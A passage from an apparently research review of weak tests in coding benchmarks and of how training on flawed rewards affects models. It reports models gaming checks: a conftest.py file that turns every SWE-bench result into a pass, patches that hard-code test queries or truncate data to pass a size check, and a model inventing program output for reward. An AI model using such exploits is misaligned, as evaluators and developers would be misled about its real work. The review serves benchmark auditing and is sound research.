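Only 13 of the 94 volunteers finished the task, and they knew that researchers would study their tests, so the sample is small and its developers were probably more diligent than most. Aniche and colleagues suggest that the developers paid attention to bad inputs because they were concentrating on testing. Someone who adds tests at the end of a bug fix may give them less thought. Happy-path bias is therefore best seen as a matter of degree, since developers test some errors and overlook others.

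### What well-tested libraries leave out

Tests that have accumulated over years, from many contributors, could in principle make up for the habits of any one of them. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, examined ten popular Java libraries and found gaps in all of them. One example comes from Commons Lang, the library that Aniche and colleagues used. Its method `Triple.emptyArray` promises to return an empty array, and to return the same array object every time. The only test checks that the array is empty. This runs all of the method's code, but if someone changed the method to create a new array on each call, the test would still pass. One more line would catch the change:

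```java
assertSame(Triple.emptyArray(), Triple.emptyArray());
```

To search for such gaps, Paul and Holmes had a language model read the documentation and code of 8,922 methods and list the behaviours a user could expect, which came to 20,729. The model then read the tests that run each method and found no apparent test for 5,083 of these behaviours. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 71.3% of the 5,083 were real gaps, or about 3,625, which is 17.5% of all the behaviours listed.

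Paul and Holmes call 17.5% a lower bound, because the model may fail to list some behaviours and may wrongly count others as tested. They also left out every method that no test runs. But the correction relies on a sample of 100, and sampling error alone could put the figure between about 15% and 20%. The rate ranges from 6.6% in Commons CLI to 29.3% in JFreeChart, though the differences between libraries are less certain than the overall rate, because they applied the same correction to each library.

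They sorted the most common gaps into six kinds.

| Kind of behaviour | Example of what no test checked |
|---|---|
| Exceptions | The method reports a specific error if its input is missing |
| Side effects | The method leaves existing entries in a collection as they were |
| Missing or empty inputs | The method returns nothing if a table lacks the requested key |
| Construction and configuration | A new table is empty and has the requested maximum size |
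| Content of the returned value | The method returns the value an element had before an update |
| Rules of the calculation | The method cuts an end position back to the length of the array |

Happy-path bias explains why test writers leave out exceptions and missing or empty inputs. It explains the other omissions less well, because most of them involve normal operation. For example, a test may run the code that updates an element but never check the old value it returns. Some of these gaps probably come from another habit, checking only the most obvious result.

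Code coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run, would not reveal most of these gaps. Among methods in which the tests ran every line, 38.2% still had at least one untested behaviour. Developers in different projects who stop writing tests once coverage looks good could therefore leave similar gaps.

Every library has gaps. This shows that weak tests are common, but it does not show that the libraries share particular weaknesses more often than they would by chance. Paul and Holmes do not report how many gaps of each kind each library has, so it is impossible to tell whether, for example, all ten neglect side effects or a few account for most of those cases.

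### How often tests trigger exceptions

Hora and Fraser measured one of these kinds directly in Python, the language of the SWE-bench tasks. A Python program raises an exception when it cannot continue normally, and the exception stops the program unless other code handles it. They ran the tests of 25 systems and recorded every exception. The systems include Pylint, Flask and Requests, which are also sources of SWE-bench tasks. Of the 5,372 methods that the tests ran, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. The median method in that group raised an exception in 10% of its calls. One Pylint method raised an exception once in about 1.28 million calls.

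| System | Methods that raised an exception | Median share of calls that raised one, in those methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint | 17.8% | 7% |
| Flask | 27.5% | 15% |
| Requests | 25.3% | 12.5% |
| All 25 systems | 21.4% | 10% |

These figures do not show how many errors went untested. One call can be enough to test an error properly, however many ordinary calls there are. The methods that never raised an exception include some that cannot fail and probably others whose failures nobody tested, and the recordings do not show which are which. Some methods raise exceptions as part of their normal work, and 11.8% of the methods that raised any exceptions did so in at least 90% of their calls.

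An exception can also occur during a test without anyone having set out to test it. Requests has a function that checks whether text is a valid internet address by trying to convert it and catching the exception if that fails. An exception occurred in 15 of the function's 52 calls, but 13 of those 15 came indirectly from tests of other things.

Hora and Fraser cite two earlier studies of Java that counted tests written specifically for exceptions. Dalton and colleagues found at least one such test in 60.9% of projects, so about four in ten had none. Marcilio and Furia found that these tests made up 13% of all tests. It is hard to say whether 13% is too low, because the right share depends on how often the software can fail. But a project with no such tests very probably has gaps in its testing.

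### Tests written for one fix

A developer who opens a pull request already has a fix. Its tests help convince colleagues that the fix works, and later detect changes that accidentally undo it. Because reviewers can also read the fix, the tests do not need to rule out mistakes it plainly does not make.

Tests written for one patch can miss mistakes that other patches make. When SymPy's developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates in sympy-22714, they had little reason to test that genuinely imaginary coordinates still cause an error. An agent's patch that sometimes skipped the check therefore passed the tests.

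The same purpose also makes tests over-strict. While only one version of the fix exists, its author can safely write tests that depend on any detail of it, such as the name of a new function or the exact words of a warning. The pylint-4551 tests require a specific function name, which caused no trouble in Pylint itself. The requirement became a fault when the benchmark used the tests to judge patches by programmers who could not know the name.

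SWE-bench and its successors validate tasks by running the tests on only two programs, the old code and the gold patch, so this validation does not correct either problem. Real suites are less extreme, but the check would pass a suite that accepted every program except the old code, or one that accepted only an exact copy of the gold patch.

The purpose of tests from pull requests explains why they are weak, but only partly why they would be weak in the same way, because each fix makes different mistakes unlikely. Two omissions should still recur, because developers are likely to test the case in the bug report more carefully than similar cases, and the function they changed more carefully than code that depends on it. In a bug fix, the reported case replaces the happy path as the main case to test, even if it is an unusual input. The Pillow test in R2E-Gym, for example, uses a two-colour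 image because such an image crashed the old code.

Leaving other cases untested can be reasonable for a project. The developer who preferred to wait and see about very large numbers was weighing the effort of another test against a problem that might never occur. If it does occur, the developers can fix it and add a test then. But a coding environment built from an earlier version keeps the gap unless someone updates its tests.

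This explanation relies more on how pull requests work than on experiments. Researchers could test it directly by having developers write one set of tests to accompany their own fix and another to judge strangers' fixes, then comparing what each set misses.

### Do language models overlook different things?

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, prompting each model in four different ways. This produced 14,320 sets of tests, of which 10,329 ran successfully and contained real tests. For each function, the researchers listed inputs that a thorough tester would try, based on the types of its parameters and the values that its code compares them with. They then checked which of these inputs the tests used.

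| Kind of input | How often the tests included it |
|---|---|
| Text that differs from every value the code compares it with | 100% |
| Both values of a true-or-false setting | about 93% for each |
| An empty text or collection | 38.8% |
| A missing value (null) | 34.8% |
| A negative number | 23.8% |

The models' tests tended to include inputs that the code or the parameter's type spelled out, and often left out inputs that neither specified. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, so the pattern is not limited to one company's training. Negative numbers and empty inputs were also among the weakest categories in a separate set of 700 simple functions. Having several models write tests might therefore add less variety than hoped.

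Tests missed some kinds of error handling more often than others. Shi and colleagues made small changes to the functions and recorded whether the tests failed. The tests failed 47.5% of the time when the change removed a line that deliberately raises an exception, but only 10% of the time when it emptied a block of code that handles one. A line that raises an exception is often beside the condition that triggers it, so the test writer can see what input to try. To reach code that handles an exception, the writer may have to make some other part of the program fail. The 10% figure may exaggerate the problem, because emptying a block that only writes a message to a log might not change anything worth testing.

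How a model is prompted makes a large difference. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 tested a missing value in 33% of the cases where one applied. When it first wrote a plan that covered inputs and error conditions, the share rose to 66%. For Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, the share rose only from 22% to 33%. The models could evidently produce more of these tests than they did by default, but they still left many out even after planning.

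Shi and colleagues describe the pattern as the happy-path bias found in human-written tests, but they measured no human tests, so the comparison depends on earlier research. Some omissions may also be sensible, since a missing value or a negative number may be meaningless for a particular function. Their program could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

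Paul and Holmes compare generated tests with human ones more directly. For four of their ten libraries, they examined tests generated by EvoSuite, which searches for inputs that run as much of the code as possible, and by ASTER, which uses a language model. The developers' own tests for these libraries left about 16% of the expected behaviours unchecked, compared with 20.6% for EvoSuite's and 27.1% for ASTER's. Both generators' tests nonetheless ran nearly all the code in most of the methods they covered. Neither generator uses the documentation, which may be one reason their tests have gaps.

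The comparison is rough, because the generators covered different sets of methods and Paul and Holmes reused the correction they had worked out for developers' tests. In one library, Commons JXPath, EvoSuite's rate was lower than the developers', at 15.8% against 20.2%. More importantly, Paul and Holmes do not report whether the generated tests missed the same behaviours as the human ones. If the two sets of tests missed different behaviours, combining them would close many of the gaps.

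### Errors copied from code into tests

A test writer who reads the code before writing the tests may also copy its mistakes. HumanEval's original answer to problem 124, for instance, wrongly rejected the 31st day of every month. Someone who trusted that code could write a test that requires 31 December to be invalid. The faulty program would pass this test, and a correct one would fail it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this kind of mistake hides a fault. They had five language models write programs for HumanEval+, MBPP and the harder BigCodeBench. They kept programs that gave wrong answers on some but no more than half of the reference tests, and if a task had several, they used the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it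 failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone, in a fresh conversation, detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests it wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty program. The difference appeared in all five models and ranged from 8 to 18 percentage points. Asking a model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not make up for the harm of seeing the code.

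Tests written with the code in view seem to have missed more faults because their expected answers were wrong, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those answers directly. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran do not seem to explain the difference. After writing the faulty program, four of the five models wrote more tests than they did from the description alone, and the share of the code that the tests ran changed by less than two percentage points. Tests written with the code in view also often exercised the faulty behaviour at least as frequently as tests written from the description alone. Models given the code made little use of the description, since tests based on both detected only about two percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone.

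People do something similar. In the experiment by Aniche and colleagues, seven of the 13 developers were at some point unsure what the method should return, so they ran it and accepted its output as correct without checking the documentation. According to Konstantinou and colleagues, many automatic generators treat a program's output as correct by design, because their tests are meant to protect its current behaviour.

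Even the tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults. That figure should not be taken as a general failure rate, because the researchers deliberately kept faults that are hard to expose. Konstantinou and colleagues varied what the test writer could see, but did not compare a model's tests of its own programs with another model's tests of the same programs. Their result is therefore good evidence that reading faulty code makes tests worse, but much weaker evidence that a model's tests miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes in its code.

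### From ordinary software to coding environments

None of these studies measured the test suites that coding environments use, so their percentages do not apply directly to those suites. Paul and Holmes studied the complete suites of Java libraries, while SWE-bench runs only the test files that a pull request edited, which should leave more of a project's behaviour unchecked. But most patches affect only a small part of a project, and an untested behaviour matters only if a wrong patch could plausibly break it. The 17.5% rate therefore does not estimate how many wrong patches would pass.

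The evidence on exceptions is more directly relevant, because SWE-bench draws tasks from three of the systems that Hora and Fraser studied. But they recorded what happens across a whole project's tests, not in the tests for individual tasks. Many bug reports are about crashes, so the tests for those tasks may contain more errors and odd inputs than a project's tests usually do.

The kinds of omission are more likely to carry over to coding environments than the rates. Paul and Holmes found that developers' tests leave out missing inputs, empty inputs and error handling, and Shi and colleagues found these gaps in models' tests too. Developers and models also write the test suites in coding environments, so those suites probably often omit the same cases, except where the issue itself concerns them.

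The harm from copying depends on how the environment was built. If a model writes tests for a fix that developers have merged, the code it reads is usually correct. The main risk is that its tests will require incidental details of that fix, or cover only the inputs that the code suggests. If a model writes both the reference solution and the tests, the same mistake can appear in both. The before-and-after check would not catch it, because the faulty solution passes the faulty tests.

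If test writers leave out the same things mainly from habit, environments from many different builders will still share most of their gaps, whether people or models write the tests. If they do so mainly because they have one particular fix in mind, tests by someone who has seen only the task should catch many of the errors that pull-request tests miss. Konstantinou and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, but they come from small programs with faults, not from repositories with correct fixes.

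## Do the same gaps recur across repositories and benchmarks?

Several of the best-known coding environments take their tests from merged changes, so they could have similar gaps even though different groups built them.

### One recipe under several names

SWE-bench Pro closely follows SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presents it as a harder benchmark that builds on SWE-bench's practices, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People checked every task and wrote a fuller description with a list of requirements, but each task is still a change that a project merged, and its tests come from the same change. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five benchmarks, describes Pro as SWE-bench's recipe applied to other repositories.

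Pro also scores each task on only a listed subset of the project's tests. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that the original scripts for Go projects ran every test in the repository, although only the listed ones affected the score.

Training sets follow the recipe to different degrees.

| Environment | Source of the tasks | Source of the tests |
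|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Merged pull requests | The same pull requests |
| SWE-bench Pro | Merged changes | The same changes, with human review |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Merged pull requests | The same pull requests |
| R2E-Gym | Commits | The same commits, or a test generator |
| SWE-smith | Bugs inserted into working code | Existing tests that the bug breaks |

All five environments rely on the same before-and-after check, which never runs the tests against a wrong fix. Some also share source code. More than 3,500 of R2E-Gym's 8,100 tasks come from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, so any testing habits peculiar to those projects affect both.

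Pro's public part uses none of SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so comparing it with Verified shows the effect of changing the code while building the benchmark in much the same way. DeepSWE's creators also changed the method, writing 113 new tasks for 91 repositories, with tests meant to accept any correct solution.

### The same tools on Verified and Pro

Yu and colleagues ran SWE-ABS, their tool for strengthening tests, on Verified and on 150 Pro tasks. The new tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.46 percentage points on Pro and 14.56 on Verified. The tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests on 97 of the 150 Pro tasks (64.7%), compared with 50.2% of the tasks in Verified. Yu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not limited to one benchmark and that a harder benchmark can still have weak tests.

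The results support both conclusions, but the two drops are less comparable than they look. The Pro sample includes only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the Verified figures cover all 500 tasks. The starting scores probably differ too. The average agent had passed 73.6% of Verified, so a drop of 14.56 points removed about a fifth of its passes. Yu and colleagues don't give the average for the Pro sample, but if it were 50%, the drop of 16.46 points would have removed about a third. They also corrected over-strict new tests on Verified but mention no such check for Pro.

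TestJack rejects a much larger share of passing patches on Pro than on Verified. For each passing patch, an AI agent looks for a requirement that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The tool keeps the test only if the gold patch passes it and the patch being checked fails. A second agent then discards tests for anything not requested in the task description. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 attempt every task in both benchmarks twice. TestJack rejected 61 of the model's 805 passing patches on Verified (7.6%) and 219 of 751 on Pro (29.2%).

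Pro's tests may be worse, but its tasks also give the tool more to check. A typical Verified task comes with a bug report. A Pro task lists its requirements and involves a larger change, averaging 107 lines in four files, so a patch can fall short in more ways.

### Differences between projects

Within Verified, the share of tasks on which SWE-ABS rejected a passing patch varies a good deal between repositories.

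| Repository | Tasks | Tasks with a rejected patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 102 | 44% |
| SymPy | 75 | 34 | 45% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 35 | 80% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 22 | 65% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Astropy | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| xarray | 22 | 9 | 41% |
| pytest | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Pylint | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Requests, Seaborn and Flask | 11 | 8 | 73% |

Differences this large would be very unlikely if every repository had the same underlying rate. The number of weak tasks in a benchmark therefore depends on the projects as well as the recipe, perhaps on how their developers test or how much detail their output contains. The number of agents that pass a project's tasks also affects the figures, because SWE-ABS can reject only patches that passed.

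Results in the Pro sample vary by language. SWE-ABS rejected a patch on 49 of 65 Python tasks (75%), 30 of 48 Go tasks (63%), 16 of 26 JavaScript tasks (62%) and two of 11 TypeScript tasks (18%). Eleven tasks are too few to show that TypeScript projects have better tests. Those tasks may come from only one or two repositories, and GPT-5, which wrote the new tests, may be worse at exposing errors in TypeScript.

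Weak tests do not seem to be especially concentrated in Django and SymPy, which supply 306 of Verified's 500 tasks (61.2%). In the earlier *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues found 76 of their 92 wrong Verified patches (82.6%) in these two projects, but most of that share reflects the projects' size. The excess is weak evidence of concentration because the 92 patches belong to only 26 tasks, and a single badly tested task can contribute many patches. SWE-ABS found nearly ten times as many weak tasks, and only 54.2% of them were in Django and SymPy, slightly less than the two projects' share of the benchmark.

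### How many Pro tasks have weak tests?

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit of Pro's public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use it.

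Weak tests, which check too little, are a minority of these faults. OpenAI also counted over-strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that mislead. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher judged them to be the main fault in 4.1%. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other.

Dan and colleagues reached a similar figure when they repaired Pro. They changed or dropped 480 of its 731 tasks and recorded weak tests as the main defect in 34 of them, or 4.7% of the benchmark. Other methods find weak tests in far more tasks.

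| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 4.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 9.4% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 4.7% |
| Rajan, repaired version | Sampled tasks that accept a deliberately wrong patch | 23% |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing patches that violate a requirement | 29.2% |
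| Yu and colleagues | Sampled tasks where new tests reject a passing patch | 64.7% |

The low figures come from reviews that were poorly suited to finding weak tests. Dan and colleagues had one agent compare each description with the tests and the gold patch without running anything. Another audit examined only failed attempts, so it could not find wrong patches that passed. They also counted each task under only one defect, so weak tests could go uncounted in a task with a more obvious fault. OpenAI's engineers saw only the tasks the filter had flagged.

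Rajan used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to try to get wrong patches past the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired version, and succeeded on 23. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed the tests but Rajan's checks of its correctness were inconclusive.

Audits of DeepSWE disagree even more. TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing patches, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. The two audits used different versions of the benchmark and different sets of patches, but their raw findings were close. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) behaved differently from the gold patch on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models reviewed these differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12. Most of the gap between 43.5% and 0.9% therefore seems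 to come from how the audits decided which differences count as errors.

The audits also give conflicting evidence on whether hand-written tests are better. TestJack rejected a larger share of patches on DeepSWE than on Pro, which suggests that abandoning pull-request tests does not solve the problem. But Rajan's attacks succeeded on only 8% of DeepSWE tasks, compared with 23% in the repaired Pro, so hand-written tests may help. Both findings could be right, because an honest attempt at one of DeepSWE's long tasks has many chances to miss a requirement, while the tests may still be hard to satisfy with a crude shortcut.

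### Similar omissions in different places

If the gaps share a cause, the same kinds of omission should recur even where the rates differ. The table shows how Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that SWE-ABS rejected, and gives examples.

| Mistake | Patches | Example | What the original tests left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic | 47 | Django's "Save as new" button requires two permissions instead of one | A user with only the permission to add |
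| Incomplete fix | 35 | SymPy returns a general permutation where a user's own subclass should be preserved | Operations on a subclass |
| Wrong type | 7 | Django's database command fails on a numeric password | A password that is not text |
| Boundary case | 6 | Sphinx turns `A[()]` into `A[]` | An empty pair of parentheses |
| Off by one | 1 | Pylint looks one place too far along its search path and leaves in a folder it should remove | A particular order of folders |
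| Other | 4 | | |

The two largest categories are too broad to show that tests share a gap. Almost any missing test could let through faulty logic. The table also counts patches rather than tasks, so one task can be counted many times. The numeric password in django-10973 alone accounts for 25 of the 2,184 rejected patches. Yu and colleagues did not produce the same breakdown for Pro, so the table cannot show whether the mix of categories is similar there.

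In Verified, the patch for django-13279 failed a test in a file that the benchmark does not run. Yao and colleagues found the same gap in a Pro task from Navidrome, a music server. The task was to store the locations of album images in the database and make the server scan its files again. GPT-5.6 added a field for the locations to the program but did not create the database column to hold them. The only test on the task's list checks that a folder scan finds the file `cover.jpg`, one of the six behaviours that Yao and colleagues identified in the task. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on the patch with an error about the missing column, but they are not on the list.

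Another recurring gap is testing only one example. The tests for SymPy's `kernS` add only the expression from the bug report. In a Pro task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the program had to move readers' notes between records and count those it could not move because of a conflict. The test includes only one conflicting note, so GPT-5.6's patch passes even though it reports one failure however many notes conflict.

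Hand-written tests can also check too little of a result. One DeepSWE task requires compressed snapshots of running programs, but its test checks only that one snapshot is smaller than another. When the compressed data was not small enough, a patch by Gemini 3.1 Pro cut off the end, which made the file unreadable but short enough to pass. The Pillow test in R2E-Gym has an even larger gap, since it does not check the inverted image at all.

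Happy-path bias does not explain all the gaps. In a Pro task that Dan and colleagues describe, the developers tested only the error cases and left out normal use. The task comes from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, and requires a new cache to store recent results. A cache that never saves or returns anything passes the tests.

These cases show that similar omissions occur in tests from different projects and even from different recipes. They do not show how common such omissions are, because the researchers chose the cases as clear illustrations.

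### Flaws that cover a whole benchmark

Wider surveys pay less attention to individual tests. Rajan cites an automated audit called ABA that flagged more than a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, but ABA looks for broken tasks of any kind. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a tool called BenchJack to search ten benchmarks for ways to score points without doing the work. BenchJack found 219 flaws in eight classes and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks.

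The most damaging flaws were in the grading software. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch can add a nine-line file named `conftest.py`, which the test program pytest loads automatically. The benchmark restores the test files that the pull request edited but leaves this new file in place, and the file changes every result to a pass. This works on nearly every task, so its leak universality is close to 1. The most common major flaws were running the agent and the grader in the same environment and relying on output that the agent could alter, and they often occurred together.

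The class closest to weak tests is what Wang and colleagues call evaluation logic gaps, where an answer can score by meeting an easier condition than the intended one. BenchJack found many of these, but exploiting them usually required a separate method for each task. Two test suites can have the same kind of omission without accepting the same answer. For example, a patch can pass the Open Library test by reporting one failure, but this does not work for Navidrome.

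### Has anyone measured the overlap?

Researchers have found weak tests in every coding benchmark they have searched thoroughly, and some of the omissions look alike. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but no published audit appears to have tested whether the gaps overlap more than chance would predict. Auditors counted the gaps but not the tests that caught the same kinds of error, so the seven patches with type errors, for example, could reflect a few carelessly written suites or an omission that nearly all suites share.

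SWE-ABS comes closest, because it plants errors in gold patches. But it has GPT-5 generate different errors for each task, targeting ones that the existing tests miss. If every task used the same list of error kinds, researchers could measure how much the gaps in two suites overlap, much as Ron and colleagues do for the failures of two programs. Their measure, φ, is 1 if both programs fail on exactly the same inputs, about 0 if their failures overlap little, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails.

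Without such a measurement, much of the resemblance could come from the agents. In a DeepSWE task about storing website cookies, nine of the 42 passing patches failed an added test in exactly the same way. Nogueira and colleagues found that even failures that look different can have one cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, most of which came from the same faulty approach. A single model had written 11 of the programs. If models often write incomplete fixes, auditors will find incomplete fixes in every benchmark, even if the gaps in the benchmarks' tests have little in common.

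The auditors' methods could also make benchmarks look more alike than they are. Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7, an open model, on 50 Verified tasks, and each version of SWE-ABS rejected patches on 31 of them. The total therefore does not seem to depend on using GPT-5. But both versions used the same steps and prompts, and Yu and colleagues do not report whether the two sets of 31 tasks were the same.

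TestJack's method can also hide shared gaps. When most models miss a requirement that the task description does not state, TestJack treats the description as at fault and does not count the patches as wrong. Yao and colleagues found at least one such requirement in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. They acknowledge that some of these requirements may be clear even though unstated, and that models may skip them because training on tests gives no credit for untested behaviour. If so, the rule excludes the errors most relevant to a study of correlated gaps.

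## What does training do with an error that many tasks reward?

A wrong program that passes its tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes both more likely. Researchers disagree about what this does to a model over a whole training run. On one account, the model keeps the errors it already had, and wrong programs make up about the same share of its passing programs after training as before. On the other, training amplifies the errors, and that share grows because the errors earn reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe both accounts and suggest that the outcome depends on how many tasks reward the same mistake. If they are right, test gaps that let the same mistake pass in many tasks do more harm than the same number of unrelated gaps.

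### Why a model might only inherit its errors

Training starts from an existing model, called the base model, and developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the new model drifts away from it. At the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the trained model writes each program y with probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, r(y) is the reward (1 or 0), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so the proportions among them do not change.

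Suppose the base model solves a task correctly in 30% of its attempts, writes a wrong program that passes in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. With a weak penalty, training removes nearly all the failures and leaves about 75% correct programs and 25% wrong ones. The wrong program becomes two and a half times as common, but its share of the passing programs remains a quarter. Li and colleagues average this share over all tasks and call it the hack fraction, although the errors need not involve any attempt to cheat. Inheritance means that the hack fraction stays constant. This is still harmful, because a perfect test suite would have removed the wrong program altogether.

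Real training runs often use little or no penalty, and they change the model in small steps. For a model that learns each task separately, Li and colleagues show that small steps favour whichever passing program is already more common. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of two passing programs and V is the task's pass rate, the logarithm of π₁/π₂ changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V)

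Training would increase the lead of whichever program starts ahead. In the example that is the correct program, but on another task it could be the wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for competing correct solutions, in which the most common one eventually takes over.

### Random errors mostly slow learning down

Much of the evidence that models tolerate bad rewards comes from experiments with random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems. Each time the model made a set of attempts at a problem, the software had a fixed chance of reversing all the test results in the set. The software made a new random choice each time the problem came up again.

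Reversing a whole set turns every credit into its negative. If A is an attempt's normal credit and p is the chance of a reversal, the average credit is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 20% the average still points in the right direction with 60% of its normal strength, and it vanishes only at 50%. In the experiment, the model's score on separate problems stayed within one percentage point of normal training at error rates up to 20%, then fell by about two points at 30% and substantially at 40%. The experiment used only 90 test problems and a few runs at each setting, so the true effect at 20% could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

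Rad and colleagues' theory explains why such errors change the speed of learning more than its destination. It uses a quantity called Youden's index:

J = (share of correct programs accepted) − (share of wrong programs accepted)

If p is now the probability that the model writes a wrong program, they find that p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except J is positive. Wrong programs therefore die out if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero. At J = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps as with perfect tests. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

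Even random errors can lower accuracy when training stops after a fixed number of steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports Rad and colleagues' results at J = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for error-free rewards. Tolerance also varies between models. In another study cited in the survey, a Qwen model withstood reversed rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

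The theory assumes that every wrong program for a task has the same chance of passing, which is not true of a weak test suite. A suite that accepts all correct programs and 15% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85, but if that 15% is a single program that always passes, longer training will not remove it. Plesner and colleagues say that their reversals do not represent persistent blind spots of this kind.

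### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on the question or the answer's content, in which case the model can learn to trigger or avoid it. They trained two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because arithmetic has exact answers, they could deliberately add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy at every step.

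Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the reward program rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, the model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct reward program.

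The words "Certainly" and "python" came with different behaviour. After "Certainly", the model usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly every attempt earned the reward, so the credits fell to zero and learning stopped. To use the word "python", the model wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

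Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average credit a correct reward program would give to answers containing the trigger. When a trigger was common at the start, a negative average led to collapse and a positive one tended to lead to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average became rarer and did no harm. An omission in code, such as a missing type conversion, probably resembles "Certainly" more than "python", because a patch can leave out the conversion and get everything else right.

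The reward program's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed final accuracy. In one experiment, the program accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. In another, it accepted such errors only on one side. The one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to lower final accuracy, especially for the larger model. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this rule pushed the model steadily towards errors on the accepted side.

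Later papers report similar results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained against reward programs that accept too much, while an exact program scored every attempt. It reports a loss of true reward in every repeat of the experiment, statistically significant in most. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell.

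Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked on every question in the training set, because any answer can begin with "Certainly". A gap in a programming test suite, however, usually lets through particular wrong programs for one task. The results therefore show the possible effects of a shared error, but may overestimate the danger of ordinary weak tests.

### Training on MBPP's original tests

Zhang tested the effect of ordinary weak tests directly by training copies of the same model on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests or the extra tests in MBPP+. Everything else was identical. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and each version of the training ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Before seeing the results, Zhang committed in writing to the main comparisons and to a rule that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would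 count as acceptable.

On 292 tasks that the models had not trained on, the model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, with a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.75 points. During training, the pass rate was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the model trained with the original tests was better, but its advantage did not carry over to new tasks.

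This bound is less reassuring because the models improved so little. Both versions gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and about 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the average gain.

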